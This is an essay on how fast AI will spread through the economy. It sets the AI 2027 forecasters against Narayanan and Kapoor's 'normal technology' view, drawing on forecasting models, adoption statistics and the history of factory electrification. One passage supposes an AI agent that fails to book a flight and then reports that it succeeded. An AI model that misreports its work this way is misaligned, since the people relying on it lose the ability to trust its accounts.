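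If Alexander is right, the decades-long feedback loop is a feature of the AI of the past twenty years. It will last only if AI never becomes more data-efficient than it is now, or at least never more so than people, and Alexander sees no reason to assume either. He thinks forecasters should estimate data efficiency, and he expects it to improve as AI gains computing power and begins to help with its own development. He applies the same reasoning to knowledge about societies, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain only as fast as experiments on people allow. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a more data-efficient AI could learn more from them.

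A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles disputed the example in a comment. To turn right at speed, a rider must briefly push the handlebars to the left. Learners do this without being told, and often refuse to believe they are doing it. The reader suspects that evolution supplied much of the skill and that practice only connects it to new controls. If so, ten hours of practice is a small part of what it took to produce a driver. But this objection weakens the comparison more than the conclusion, because an AI system could also bring abilities from earlier training to a new job, as Cotra suggested to Narayanan.

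In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's AI is already the best AI researcher in the world in September 2027, even though it learns much less efficiently than a person. The scenario measures efficiency by computing power rather than data. *AI 2027* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so everything that person knows took about 10^24 operations to learn. The AI needs about 4,000 times as many, or 4 × 10^27, to reach the same level.

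Copying makes up for this. OpenBrain trains the system once and runs 300,000 copies, while a firm that wants 300,000 trained people has to wait for each one to learn. Divided among the copies, the training takes about 1.3 × 10^22 operations each, roughly a 75th of what the human needed.

But extra computing power cannot make up for a lack of examples. If a firm handles only six hostile takeovers in a decade, an AI system needs either records of other firms' takeovers or the ability to learn from six cases, as people can.

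Even if an AI learned quickly, the firm would still have to check what it had learned. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has to make mistakes on fewer than one in 10,000. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* invoices in a row right is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/p. So however quickly the agent learned the job, the firm would need about 30,000 invoices without a mistake to be reasonably confident that it meets the standard.

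A firm can check an agent that handles invoices in a day by running it on old records. Driving is harder to check, because nobody can replay last year's traffic to see how other drivers would have reacted to a different car. Examiners can license a teenager after a short test because they know how millions of earlier teenagers turned out, but they have no such history for a new kind of AI. Alexander's argument therefore works best for jobs that leave complete records, which include a lot of office work.

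### Hiring a remote worker

A person can expect rapid change without expecting superintelligence. The simplest such forecast is that AI will soon be able to do the job of someone who works from home.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this idea in June 2024 in a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". His abstract for a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), put the growth in computing power used for training at about 3.2-fold a year, with better algorithms multiplying its effect by about as much again. Together these make a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. According to a summary by Oscar, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner thought a jump this large could take AI from a "smart high-schooler" to an expert worker. He also expected companies to remove the handicaps that confine models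 to a chat window, which would let them substitute for remote workers.

Firms already know how to take on a remote worker. They provide an account, a manager and some documents to read, without redesigning the office. If an AI system could fill the same role, a firm could adopt it and postpone most of the reorganization that Narayanan considers so slow.

Aschenbrenner described his method as extrapolating straight lines. But the lines measure inputs, and it is a judgement that 10,000 times more effective computing would produce the equivalent of an expert employee. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the essay a useful synthesis that relied on "lots of speculation and projection", and noted that Aschenbrenner had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

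By 2026 some programmers were describing something like the worker he had in mind. In a comment on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a technical lead wrote that senior engineers at his company no longer wrote code by hand. Some jobs that used to take about a week now took a one-hour meeting to agree on the specification, then two hours of work by Anthropic's model Claude under an engineer's supervision. He also reported that everyone was spending about 30% more time reviewing code. This is one person's account of one company, and both sides could use it, because the agent made some jobs much faster but also gave everyone more supervision and review to do.

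### Firms made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that even people who expect human-level AI soon underestimate it by picturing a clever assistant for everyone. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, he considers a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Its main advantage would be the ability to copy its staff. Instead of searching for a second outstanding engineer, it could make a thousand copies of the first by the afternoon. It could also merge what different copies had learned, which no human team can do. The economics blog Marginal Revolution brought the essay to a wider audience in January 2025 with the post *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*.

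Such firms matter to this dispute because a new company has no old habits to change. If incumbents took twenty years to reorganize around AI, start-ups built around it might take their customers first. Patel's essay describes what these firms would look like once human-level AI exists, but it does not establish when that will be. He gave his description only a 25% chance of being roughly right. His two collaborators, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, later founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel disclosed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had invested in it.

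Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in a May 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. His unemployment forecast is more drastic than the one in *AI 2027*, where AI does a quarter of remote jobs but unemployment barely changes. The two forecasts differ mainly in how quickly displaced people find other work, which can't be predicted from the next model's capabilities alone.

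A year later, Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark put the underlying view more carefully, arguing in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that if the technology advances as much as he thinks it will, nobody can treat it as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this inference even if they accepted the premise, because they expect even rapid advances to have slow effects. Amodei and Clark have both seen models before the public does, so their views on capabilities are worth hearing. But they know less about how a bank or an insurer would respond, and they have a commercial interest in the answer.

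### If AI research speeds up less

*AI 2027* puts nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, but the range it considers plausible extends to nearly four years. It also expects delays to compound, because a late superhuman coder would suggest that the later steps are harder too.

Much of the rapid view would still hold. Employees could still consult AI without asking permission, laboratories could use each new agent as soon as it worked, and start-ups could build themselves around agents. But the robot economy would be delayed well past 2028. Alexander's plan for dealing with red tape would also be delayed, since it requires a superintelligence to persuade people.

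Without superintelligence, a forecast of rapid change has to explain why firms would hurry. The most plausible reason is competition on cost. Suppose that wages for work that people could do remotely make up half of a firm's costs, that agents can take over a fraction *f* of that work, and that they do it for a tenth of the price. A rival that uses them cuts its total costs by

0.5 × f × 0.9

If agents can do all of the work, the rival's costs fall by 45%, and few competitors could ignore that for long. If agents can do only 30% of it, the saving is 13.5%, minus whatever the rival pays people to check the results. Established firms often survive for years against competitors with a cost advantage of that size, especially where customers value a familiar name or the law requires a licence.

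## What the two camps agree on and where they part

In July 2025, people from both camps spent a two-day workshop looking for a near-term prediction on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. Larsen attended from the *AI 2027* side and Kapoor from the other, along with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Carlini then drafted a statement of common ground, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it on November 12.

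### What both expect by 2029

Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is near. Until then, they expect that people whose task is automated can usually move to another, and that when AI automates part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck. Industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them. The *AI 2027* camp adds in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if there is a long gap between AI that matches top humans at many jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all.

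Both camps also expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They think a single system could do this by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude little from such a result. They think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that the scores do not measure the ability people care about, so a superhuman score at fixing software bugs would not show that AI can replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that scores and usefulness differ, but by less, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own research.

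The same systems might still fail at errands. None of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, though they do not predict this. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London by accident. An AI system might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. The *AI 2027* writers think developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

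All five think that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* writers agree "only barely". For Kokotajlo, whose median forecast was 2030, "probably" meant little more than even odds.

### The condition that divides them

Both sides expect a normal few years, but they also agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. People can usually move to new tasks when AI takes over old ones, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at the new tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in Asterisk that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

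So the two sides give similar answers to two conditional questions and differ mainly on how likely the condition is. Let *q* be the chance that developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, *a* the chance of abnormally rapid change if they do, and *b* the chance of it if they don't. The overall chance of rapid change is then

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose everyone accepts a 90% chance of rapid change if strong AGI arrives within the decade and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Someone who gives strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then should put the chance of rapid change at 56%, and someone who gives it a 5% chance should put the chance of rapid change at about 9%. These numbers are invented, but *AI 2027* does treat strong AGI within the decade as more likely than not.

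The agreement depends heavily on the word "deployed". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work. Some of the 69-year gap may come from the wording, since the report finds that framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. But the gap still suggests that many researchers expect a long delay between machines that could do every job and an economy in which they do. Someone could expect strong AGI in a laboratory by 2035 and still expect slow diffusion. The joint statement does not cover that position, because its condition already includes deployment.

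### Laboratory or world

Whether strong AGI is likely within a decade depends on whether developers can build it in a laboratory, as *AI 2027* predicts, or need long feedback from real use, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

The two routes differ in the order of events. If the laboratory route works, strong AGI can arrive while most hospitals use AI for little more than dictation, and adoption then begins with a system that can learn any desk job. If the system must learn from the world, many hospitals have to adopt weaker AI first so that developers can learn from its use. *Lab vs. Life* calls this dependence on lessons from use a hallmark of normal technology. Slow adoption today would then delay strong AGI, whereas on the laboratory route it would reduce AI companies' income but need not otherwise slow their research.

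Kokotajlo answers that AI research is unusually well suited to the laboratory. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is AI's need for many examples. He thinks this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. That would explain how AI could become an excellent AI researcher without much contact with hospitals or banks, but it doesn't show that AI could then do everyone else's work. For that, the automated researchers would have to discover how AI can learn unfamiliar jobs from far fewer examples.

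A reader of the joint statement proposed a good test of this in a comment. The reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to make complex travel bookings from 10 examples rather than 10,000. The number matters because almost any firm could supply 10 examples of its own work, but few could supply 10,000.

The same reader asked the *AI 2027* writers about an intermediate case in which AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research but people still supply the creative ideas. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 3.3 times as fast. That would be a large speedup, but far below the 25-fold and 50-fold speedups that *AI 2027* needs in late 2027.

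### Dates for strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor give no median date for strong AGI, but in the joint statement they expect that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Under the definition both sides accept, that would rule out strong AGI until about 2075. This is a much firmer commitment than their reluctance to describe 2035 or 2045 suggests.

The *AI 2027* writers' dates are harder to follow because the milestones have changed. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced their earlier forecasting models and predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather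 lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the closer equivalent of strong AGI. The April update moved the group's median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
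|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | November 2025 | 2030 |
| Larsen | Strong AGI | November 2025 | 2033 |
| Lifland | Strong AGI | November 2025 | 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | July 2026 | end of 2028 |

The fourth row concerns only coding, so the two-year difference between it and the first row does not mean Kokotajlo brought forward his forecast for strong AGI.

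In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore exclude delays from regulation or a government-ordered pause, and anyone who expects such delays would expect the milestones later. The group admits that it had been unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters had been ignoring such delays while its published materials implied that the forecasts included them.

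The August update includes a simple method for dating the Automated Coder. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, the Automated Coder requires an uplift of *U*, and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *d* at five months, which gives a wait of about 21 months, until about May 2028. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, and that figure gives a wait of about 44 months, until spring 2030. Even a very low estimate of how much AI helps today therefore moves the forecast date by only about two years, so the assumption that exponential growth will continue is more important than the estimate of today's uplift.

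Two other methods, based on the length of coding tasks and on AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He takes this as some reason for more confidence. But he guessed the inputs to all three methods himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards numbers that fit their existing views. Halstead's forecast is less confident than the model's, with a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

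People who share a forecasting model can still disagree by years. A commenter on the August update noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, yet had come no closer to Lifland's. Lifland replied that the persistent gap was "somewhat concerning". It fits a wider pattern that Sarma and colleagues describe, in which people with similar training in the same organization reach very different conclusions from the same data. So more data on coding may not bring Narayanan and Kapoor closer to Kokotajlo either.

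The group's record is also better on technology than on society. In August it judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that the chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had been very accurate. The next chapter, in which China consolidates its AI projects, looked more like a miss. The group's largest measured error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions mostly pointed the wrong way, which Kokotajlo conceded. Two scenarios are a small sample, but diffusion is a social process, so accurate forecasts of capabilities are only limited evidence that forecasts of its speed will be right.

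### Positions outside the pair

The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects both frameworks in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. He compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what huge numbers of people know into something others can use. Someone buying steel, for example, needs to know its price but very little about how to make it. Language models similarly condense written culture. Farrell thinks powerful technologies spread slowly because using them well can require profound social change, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

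Farrell adds a cause of delay that better AI might not remove. For example, a bank's programmers could know exactly how to reorganize around coding agents but still resist because half of them would lose their jobs. He gives no dates. He insists his view is not a midpoint between the other two, though he finds it easier to reach from Narayanan and Kapoor's view than from the other.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 takes neither side. It says progress in AI capabilities could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Adoption could be fast or slow in any of these cases.

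Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that combining parts of the two views risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the views rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

Averaging the two forecasts can produce a date that neither view supports. If one view implies that offices will change within five years and the other within 30, the midpoint is 17 or 18 years. But a person can consistently give each view a 50% chance and prepare for both. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow one way of mixing the views, since they say readers can coherently accept their arguments about the economy while doubting those about safety.

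### The cruxes

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the cruxes Alexander identifies are quite different from theirs, so an answer that moves one side may leave the other unmoved. Six questions matter most to the speed of change:

1. Are electricity, computers and the internet a good guide to AI? If they spread slowly because organizations are slow to change, AI will probably face the same delay. If the main obstacles were expensive equipment and wiring, AI may avoid much of it.
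2. How far has AI already spread? One side emphasizes how many people use it and how soon they began, and the other how often they use it and for what.
3. How firmly will safety requirements hold back AI in consequential tasks? Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, professional rules and regulation to keep their force, while Alexander points to doctors who already consult chatbots on their own initiative.
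4. Can AI do the work of its own adoption, such as connecting software, rewriting procedures, training staff and checking results? If it can, diffusion could speed up well before strong AGI, contrary to what both sides expect.
5. Does automation inside AI laboratories compound, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner? The *AI 2027* writers' dates depend on this, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other limits, to hold it back.
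6. Do the fastest or the slowest adopters set the pace? A few laboratories, start-ups and government offices might force everyone else to follow, or they might have to wait for the courts, regulators and customers they depend on.

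## Whether electricity and computers are a guide to AI

Narayanan expects firms to take decades to adapt to AI because factories took decades to adapt to electricity. The economist Paul David made that history famous with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Economists were then wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Much of what follows comes from *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), in which the energy researcher Warren Devine reconstructed factories' switch to electricity from the writings of engineers who lived through it.

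### From one steam engine to a motor for each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft along the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion from this "line shaft" to smaller shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to it. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

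Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early buyers put a motor where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else. In 1895, one motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work on its floor stayed the same.

During the 1890s, some factories divided the long shaft into shorter ones, each with its own motor and group of machines. With this "group drive", a department could switch off its motor when it had no work, and owners could put machines that did related jobs in the same shop. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on each machine and no shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it except on the largest machines, partly because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

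| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | Steam and line shafts, with group drive in some new plants |
| 1909 | About 25% | Group drive gaining ground |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive |

The percentages come from industrial statistics. The arrangements are less certain, because nobody collected comprehensive data on them and Devine had to infer them from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools.

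### Why the gains came with the layout

Cheaper power saved factories little money. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of its products, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

Rearranging the factory was worth far more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarized manufacturers' reports that driving machines with electricity often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, equipment and workers. If output rises by 25%, the cost of labour and plant per item falls by a fifth. Without shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order the work was done, so materials travelled less. Cranes could reach any part of the floor, and skylights could light it. A factory could add a department without rehanging its shafts. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would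 have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

Satisfied customers were probably the most likely to speak at Crocker's meetings, but national statistics also show large gains once unit drive had spread. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a cause that affected nearly all of them.

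Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive at least twenty years before most factories had it. Owners held back partly because replacing old plants that still worked did not pay. Power from utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. Some owners never switched to unit drive. A former employee told Devine about a shoe factory in Maine that ran its line shafts until 1962.

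The boom also had causes other than motors. After 1920, American industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier, largely because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave employers a new reason to use labour well, and a strong investment climate helped them build new plants. David and Wright attribute the boom to the combination of these changes and electrification.

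These dates give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents. Unit drive became dominant about 45 years after the first motor, but most of the reorganization happened in the last 10 or 15 of those years, after cheap power and suitable machines had become available. Countries that started later also moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's were more fully electrified than America's by 1930. Both countries could copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error. If AI follows this pattern, the first firms may need many years to find a good way of working with it, and later firms may catch up in less time.

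### The productivity J-curve

Firms spend money on reorganizing before they benefit from it, and official statistics record this spending badly. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count an investment. When its staff spend months rewriting procedures or learning a new system, the firm is also investing, but the statistics mostly show the same wages and less output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how such spending makes productivity growth look too low in a technology's early years and too high later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

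Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to redesign the firm's procedures around AI agents. Sales fall to $9 million a year, but the ten also produce new procedures worth $1 million a year, which statisticians don't count. In the third year, all 100 people serve customers, and the better procedures raise sales to $11 million. Interest on the $2 million investment and updating the procedures together cost $0.4 million a year.

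| Year | Sales | Measured productivity, compared with the start | Productivity with the procedures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $9 million | −10% | No change |
| 3 | $11 million | +10% | +6% |

Between the second and third years, measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the firm has really become only 6% more productive.

Computers required a large hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after counting the intangible investment that went with hardware and software. Their 2018 working paper puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year in between. By 2004, firms had been buying computers for decades, and they were still paying to fit software into their operations. That is good evidence for the slower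 forecast, since software resembles AI more closely than motors do.

The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. They could mean that firms are at the bottom of the J, as someone who expects rapid change can argue, or that the spending was wasted. A firm that spent $2 million on training nobody used would have the same figures after two years. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record what firms spend on training and new procedures, then check whether output rises. The theory also doesn't specify how long the dip lasts. If the firm in the example had redesigned its procedures in two months, annual statistics would barely have registered a dip.

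### Two centuries of adoption lags

Factory electrification is only one case, and a researcher could easily have picked it because it was slow. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for a general pattern across 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention (*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, 2010). This "adoption lag" ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it productively.

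Comin and Hobijn infer when a technology arrived in a country from how its use grew there. In their model, use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives and more gently later, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. In a 2008 version of their paper, they estimate from the curves for merchant steamships and motor ships that the United States adopted them in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two-thirds of the pairs of countries and technologies. When one technology was invented ten years after another, the delay between its invention and its arrival was 4.3 years shorter on average. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

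Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extend the approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their average lag is 41 years, with large differences between technologies:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
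| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The fall is real, but the last figure exaggerates it. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues count everyone who lives within range of a signal, which measures deployment rather than use. Recent technologies also haven't had time to show long lags. The data end in 2023, so the average leaves out any country that gets 4G later. Electric vehicles and personal computers, which the paper dates to the same year, show that a recent invention can still spread slowly when it needs expensive equipment.

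If we extend the trend to AI by starting with electricity's 49-year lag between invention and arrival and subtracting 4.3 years per decade, a technology invented in 2022 would arrive 11 years before its invention, which is impossible. Fink and colleagues fit a percentage decline instead, which would give a lag of about eight years. Neither number is much use for a chatbot, which people in most countries can open on the day of its release. By this measure AI has already arrived almost everywhere, and the dispute is about what happens after a technology arrives.

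The better measure for that is how intensively a country uses a technology after it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates this separately from the date of arrival, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues also estimate the two separately. Their trend implies that a technology invented a century later arrives with a 67% shorter lag, but its intensity of use, relative to advanced economies, is only 12% higher. Arrival has sped up much more than thorough use has increased, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But these figures compare poorer countries with richer ones, so they can't show how quickly an insurance company in a rich country could reorganize.

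### What AI lets firms skip

AI users avoid most of the obstacles that delayed electric factories before 1914, because they already own the devices they need and can give instructions in ordinary language. They get access sooner as a result, but the largest gains in factories came from what owners did once they had electricity.

A firm whose employees use a chatbot to draft the usual report for the usual meeting is much like the mill with one motor and 1,200 looms. The report takes less time, but the firm still holds the meeting, and the same people still approve the result.

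The comparison between electricity and AI fails because they replace different things. Electric motors replaced steam power, which was a tiny part of a factory's costs, so large gains had to come from other changes, such as reorganizing the factory. AI could replace labour, which is often the largest cost in an office. Cutting a fuel bill that is 3% of total costs by a quarter saves 0.75% of the total, while the same cut to a wage bill that is half of costs saves 12.5%. A firm might therefore gain a great deal from AI without reorganizing.

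Factories had already made one such simple replacement before 1870, when many switched from water wheels to steam engines. Devine notes that this required nothing like the later changes in layout. Aschenbrenner's AI remote worker would be a replacement of this kind. But a simple replacement works only if the substitute is at least as dependable as what it replaces. A steam engine could turn the old shaft as well as a water wheel could, and it kept running in the dry season. An unreliable agent needs people to check it, so the firm has to reorganize even around the jobs the agent can do.

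Reorganizing an office might be easier than reorganizing a factory. A firm can test a new procedure on one team for a week and drop it if it fails, whereas a factory owner had to commit to a building. On the other hand, a factory owner had to choose a replacement when a boiler wore out, while an approval process can last as long as people follow it. Factory owners could also rearrange their own floors without asking anyone, but a hospital can't change its billing without the cooperation of the insurers that pay the bills.

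Suppliers can help customers adopt a technology faster. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because new motors did not raise productivity automatically. AI companies can also send engineers to customers. An AI system that did the engineers' work itself would be new, since no motor could do that.

David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken very literally. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the historian Niall Kishtainy (2025) notes that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were a small part of the economy. Information technology had larger effects sooner. Kishtainy suggests that AI's effects may come faster still but will also require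 new ways of organizing work. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. It leaves room for a reorganization that takes ten or fifteen years, which is slower than *AI 2027* predicts but faster than the several decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### When organizations have changed quickly

Large organizations have sometimes changed within months. American carmakers stopped producing cars for civilians in February 1942 and turned to tanks, military trucks and aircraft. *AI 2027* uses this conversion as the starting point for its robot factories. The government had banned civilian car production, promised to buy the military equipment and paid for many of the plants. It also accepted a great deal of waste. Even with this support, Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, begun in 1941, did not reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

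Offices changed faster in 2020, when a large share of office staff in rich countries began working from home within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns. Most already had laptops and internet connections, and the lockdowns kept them out of the office. Because everyone switched at once, nobody had to persuade clients to accept video calls. But the switch mainly changed where people worked. They held the same meetings on screens and sent the same documents to the same managers, and many employers called them back when offices reopened. The episode is therefore good evidence that firms can adopt a tool quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can quickly redesign what their staff do.

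Competition can also force change without an emergency. David and Wright describe how a Swedish match trust, formed in 1921, soon drove Japanese matches out of foreign markets, while two large new companies set out to dominate the Japanese market. Many small Japanese factories survived by installing German-designed match-making machines that ran on small electric motors. They had to change or close, and they could buy a machine already built around a proven way of making matches.

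Today's firms have the tools, as office workers did in 2020, but most have no reason to change by a particular date. No government has forbidden them to work without AI, and no single customer has guaranteed to buy whatever they produce with it. They also have no equivalent of the German match machine, because a coding agent or chatbot does not come with a tested plan for running a bank.

Competition could push organizations to change, but factory electrification shows that even a large advantage can take a long time to force rivals to act. Manufacturers were reporting gains of 20% to 30% in 1901, yet factories with shafts and belts remained common for another two decades. Some of their owners could not get cheap power or suitable machines. A law firm that falls behind today can subscribe to the same AI agents as its rival in an afternoon, but it would still have to work out how the rival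 had reorganized its work.

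## How far AI has spread by late 2026

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, published in September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues wrote that AI differed from earlier technologies in its "unprecedented adoption speed". They reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years before, and that the internet had taken about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. The same month, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they completely disagreed with this view, and that each side seemed to grow more certain as more evidence came out. Both sides can claim the same figures because a law firm's subscription to an AI agent appears in the statistics at once, while any reorganization that follows may take years to appear.

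National surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, give some support to both the slow and the fast predictions. Americans took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. At work, though, they took it up only about as fast as the personal computer, and offices took decades to learn to use computers well.

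*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, November 2026), by a scholar of technology, called the pattern so far "totally normal" and even boring. Early adopters show what a tool can do, and most other people wait until its usefulness is obvious. That seems right as an account of how people adopt AI, but it doesn't predict how long they will take, because a technology could follow this pattern over five years or thirty.

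### People who have tried it

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about one in seven people alive, if each account belongs to a different person. More than 100 million of the users paid or had an employer who paid for them. No outside body checks OpenAI's count.

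Growth has been uneven. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the company's announcements since launch:

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

OpenAI had aimed for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), but it reached that target about eight months late. Adam Fry, OpenAI's product lead, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*, an interview in the newsletter Big Technology, that ChatGPT then added another 200 million in 60 days.

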